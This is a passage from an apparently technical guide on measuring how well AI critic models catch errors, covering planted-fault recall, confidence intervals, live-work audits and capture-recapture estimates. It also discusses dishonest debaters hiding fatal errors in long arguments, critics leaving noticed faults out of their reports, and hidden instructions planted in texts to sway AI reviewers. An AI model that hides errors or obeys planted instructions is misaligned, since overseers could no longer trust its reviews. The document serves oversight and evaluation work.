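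The team should also calculate recall separately for each kind of fault, because high overall recall can hide a blind spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted errors of four types and three levels of severity, at most four per copy of a paper. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61% of all the errors but only 18% of the errors in how a paper described its sources. A system that had to open the cited papers caught 47% of these citation errors. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could also open the cited papers but never did.

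Reading the critic's log can show why it missed a fault. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) sorts missed bugs by whether the reviewer opened the faulty file, discussed it and diagnosed the bug correctly. A critic that never opens the file may need a better mandate or more time, while one that opens it and misdiagnoses the bug may need a stronger model. Sometimes a critic notices a fault but doesn't report it. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) caught 27% of planted errors in scientific papers, and it had logged some of the others but left them out of its final review.

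### Why planted faults can be easier to find

Mahmud tested the 12 models on real and planted bugs in the same 42 chip designs, for 504 reviews of each kind. The models missed the real bug in 28 reviews and the planted one in 9. The planted bugs were changes to a single operator, such as a flipped comparison. Mahmud suggests that such a change is easy to see, whereas the real bugs came from code-writing models and were in code that looked right throughout.

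Teo and colleagues found a much larger gap. They inserted contradictions into AI conference papers, and their system caught more than 70% of those that affected a main claim. On withdrawn papers with real errors, it caught 16% or 26%, depending on how closely the review had to match the stated reason for withdrawal. The two results aren't fully comparable, because an inserted error counted as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it, and most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, not machine learning.

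Inserting a fault can leave traces in the text. People who read 50 of the inserted contradictions rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding sentences. Faults that look natural can still be unrepresentative of real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's deliberately faulty programs with those of real students. Annotators took 84% of the model's programs for human work and rated its errors as more plausible than the real ones. But faulty conditions and boundary errors made up 68% of the model's bugs, while more than a quarter of the students' programs fitted none of the named categories.

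The most direct check is to compare the critic's miss rates on planted and natural faults in the same kind of work, as Mahmud did. A team can also check whether its planting method produces the errors that the producer makes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 multiplications that a model had got wrong and counted how many of those mistakes appeared in exactly the same form among the planted ones. Exact matches are unlikely in most work, but a team could sort 50 natural and 50 planted errors into the same categories and compare the counts in each.

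Natural errors would be better test material, but there are often too few of them. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* had only 31 natural cases for comparing a critic that reviews three planned steps at a time with one that reviews single steps. The three-step version caught 9.7 points more, but the 95% interval ran from −3.2 to 25.8 points, so the comparison doesn't establish which version is better.

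### How many cases to test

A critic that catches 18 of 20 planted faults has an observed recall of 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gives this interval for a pilot study with the same counts. It comes from Wilson's formula for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

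where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this is (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or 0.70 to 0.97. More cases narrow the range, but slowly:

| Faults caught | Plausible recall |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87–93% |

Twenty faults are enough to identify a critic that misses most errors, but not to choose between one that catches 18 and one that catches 15. The test needs a similar number of clean answers. A critic that rejects none of 20 clean answers could still have a false-rejection rate as high as 16%, which could do a lot of damage if the producer is usually right. If it rejects none of 100, the upper limit falls to about 4%.

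The formula is valid only if the cases are independent. A team learns less from twenty faults in two documents than from twenty faults in twenty documents, because a critic that misunderstands a document may miss every fault in it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* therefore calculates its intervals by resampling whole papers.

Running a critic several times on the same case shows how consistent it is, but doesn't add to the sample. Snyk (2026), a security company, ran each of its AI code reviews five times. The model's findings that matched Snyk's reference list of bugs were consistent across runs. Of its 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

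### Auditing live work

Planted faults only cover errors the team thought of, so the team also needs to know which errors the critic misses in practice. Suppose the critic reviews 1,000 live answers and accepts 800, of which 600 have a high confidence rating and 200 a low one. People check 50 random answers from each group and find one wrong in the high-confidence group and 17 in the low-confidence group. Applying these error rates to the full groups gives an estimated 12 + 68 = 80 wrong answers, or 10% of those accepted.

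Pooling the 100 checks without weighting would give 18%, because the sample contains too many low-confidence answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this kind of weighting and notes that the confidence ratings don't have to be accurate. The estimate depends only on random sampling within each group.

Calculating recall also requires knowing how many of the rejected answers were wrong. If 120 of the 200 rejected answers were wrong, the critic caught 60% of the 200 wrong answers and falsely rejected 80 of the 800 right ones (10%). The auditors shouldn't see the critic's verdict, and they should have to record evidence, because people can approve faulty work as quickly as models do.

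With both rates, the team can estimate the producer's accuracy from the critic's verdicts alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures a judge's error rates on a sample that people have also labelled and uses them to correct its pass rate. If A is the share of all answers that the critic accepts, R the share of right answers it accepts and W the share of wrong ones, then

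producer's accuracy = (A − W) / (R − W).

In the example, this gives (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 80%. Suppose a new producer makes subtler mistakes, and the critic accepts 60% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. If the critic still accepts 80% of all answers, the true accuracy is (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60), or about 67%, but a team using the old rates would still calculate 80%.

### Estimating the errors that both critics missed

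Two critics that review the same work separately can give a rough estimate of how many errors are left. Suppose the first finds 12 real errors and the second finds 10, with six on both lists. The second critic found six of the first critic's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all errors. Its own 10 would then be about half of the total:

estimated total = first critic's errors × second critic's errors / shared errors = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

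Together, the critics found 16 different errors, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's first use in software inspection to 1992.

The estimate assumes that one critic is no more likely to find an error because the other has found it. If the critics tend to notice the same errors, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the work contains 20 errors and the critics again find 12 and 10, but nine of the errors are found by both. The formula gives 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13, which is also the number of different errors the critics have found between them. The estimate therefore suggests that no errors are left, although seven remain.

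Human inspectors have a similar problem, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low.

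Shared failures can badly distort the estimate, as Theodoro's study found when it used the method to count actions missing from AI agents' activity logs. When two logs lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. An estimate that also used a different kind of record, the final state of the system, did so in 269. Theodoro also found that the method can fail without any sign in its output. A team that wants to estimate remaining errors should therefore compare the critic with a person or a set of tests, not with a similar model.

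False findings raise the estimate instead. If each critic's list also contained two invented errors, the formula would give 14 × 12 / 6 = 28. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same effect in wildlife studies, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. Only confirmed errors should go into the formula.

### The "Team of Rivals" deployment

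*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports on 522 live sessions of a financial analysis system. One critic checks the code, another checks the charts, and a third reviews the final output. Each can veto the work and send it back.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The critics approved the first attempt | 130 |
| The work passed after objections to code or charts | 344 |
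| The work passed after objections to the final output | 7 |
| The user rejected the result | 41 |

The reported 7.9% rate of escaped errors comes from the 41 sessions that users rejected. But users can reject correct work because they dislike its style, and they can accept a wrong total without noticing. The true rate could be higher or lower, and finding out would require auditing the sessions that users accepted.

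Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false rejections, because they had no record of whether the work was right before a critic objected. Yet they count all 392 sessions in which a critic intervened as having errors, which gives an initial error rate of 75%. If some of the objections were mistaken, that rate is too high, and so is the reported 88% share of errors caught by the code and chart critics. They could have measured false rejections by having experts label a sample of first attempts.

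They also calculate an expected escape rate of 7.8% by assuming that the layers of critics fail independently. The observed rate is 7.9%, but this match is not evidence for the assumption. The calculation multiplies 392/522 by 48/392 by 41/48, which cancels to 41/522, the observed rate. The two figures differ only because of rounding.

In a separate test, the system got 18 of 20 runs of an invoice-matching task right, compared with 6 of 10 for a single agent. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14 on an exact test), and since every run used the same nine invoices, the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

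Retries used 38.6% of the credits in the 392 sessions. The 28% of sessions with six or more extra attempts used 68% of the retry credits. Some of these sessions probably involved hard tasks and others disputes over mistaken objections, but nobody can tell how many of each without a false-rejection rate.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the missed errors to unclear requirements, matters of taste and special cases such as the dates of a company's financial year. They conclude that about 93% is a practical ceiling for automated checking on such tasks. That ceiling probably applies only to critics with the same information, since a critic that could look up the financial year might catch an error in it.

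### Blind spots the test set should probe

A critic that uses the same source as the producer will tend to confirm whatever the source gets wrong. To test for this, a team can change a figure in a copy of the source and have the producer work from that copy. A critic with an independent reference should notice the conflict, while one without can at best report that it did not check the figure. Mahmud's experiment had only one module that all 12 models failed, and they failed it because its specification did not match the reference code. Their agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because they had all relied on the same faulty specification.

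Sometimes neither agent can reach the evidence needed to settle a question. The team can test this case by removing the document that contains it from both agents' files. The critic should then abstain and report what evidence is missing, so a confident approval counts as a failure even if the answer is right. The test set should also include a few ambiguous requests, because both agents can misread a question in the same way.

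Long arguments are harder to check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no fix for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an idealised case of a flaw that a critic can't find. One debater splits a question into many smaller claims and answers them all, one incorrectly. Both debaters know that one answer is wrong, but finding it would take more computation than either can manage. The paper proposes having the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of identifying the false one. The result is theoretical and depends on assumptions about the argument, so it doesn't give developers a ready-made solution.

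The problem affects any critic that must locate a fault exactly before it can reject an answer. Suppose a 300-step derivation predicts a value that contradicts a reliable measurement. The critic can show that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step failed, and its mandate should let it report that. If it has no such evidence and can't follow the whole argument, it should abstain. A team can test for the problem by giving the critic short and long versions of the same flawed argument and comparing its recall.

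The test set should also include texts with hidden instructions meant to influence the critic, since Teo and colleagues confirmed that AI reviewers are vulnerable to them.

### Signs that a critic stage is failing

| Symptom | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The critic approves almost everything | It repeats the producer's claims, it can't see the evidence, or the producer really is that good | Send it answers with planted faults |
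| The critic rejects almost everything | It invents requirements, or the pipeline records technical failures as rejections | Send it answers known to be right |
| The same objection keeps coming back | The objection is mistaken, the producer can't fix the fault, or the critic never sees the reply | Have a person judge the objection |
| Revisions change nothing | The producer only rewords the text, or the finding doesn't say what would resolve it | Compare the conclusions and repeat the check named in the finding |

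Comparing a critic's approval rate with the producer's error rate can show whether the approval rate is plausible. If audits show that the producer is wrong 20% of the time and the critic rejects only 2% of its answers, the critic catches at most 10% of the errors. If the critic instead rejects 90% of the answers, it rejects at least 70 of every 80 correct ones.

A critic that rejects too much correct work may need only a different prompt, not a different model. In Mahmud's tests, GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules when it had to give its verdict before its reasons. When it had to trace the code first and give the verdict last, its overall accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. A majority vote over five runs of the same model didn't help any of the three models Mahmud tried, because the runs nearly always agreed.

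The critic may word the same objection differently each time, so the log should identify each finding by its location and the claim it challenges, which lets reviewers spot repeats.

If the log counts every edit, it can overstate how often the producer fixes the errors the critic reports. Suppose the critic reports that a total is wrong, and the producer changes "the total is $4,200" to "the total appears to be $4,200". The log would count this edit even though the total is still wrong. It should therefore also record whether the new version passes the check that the old one failed.
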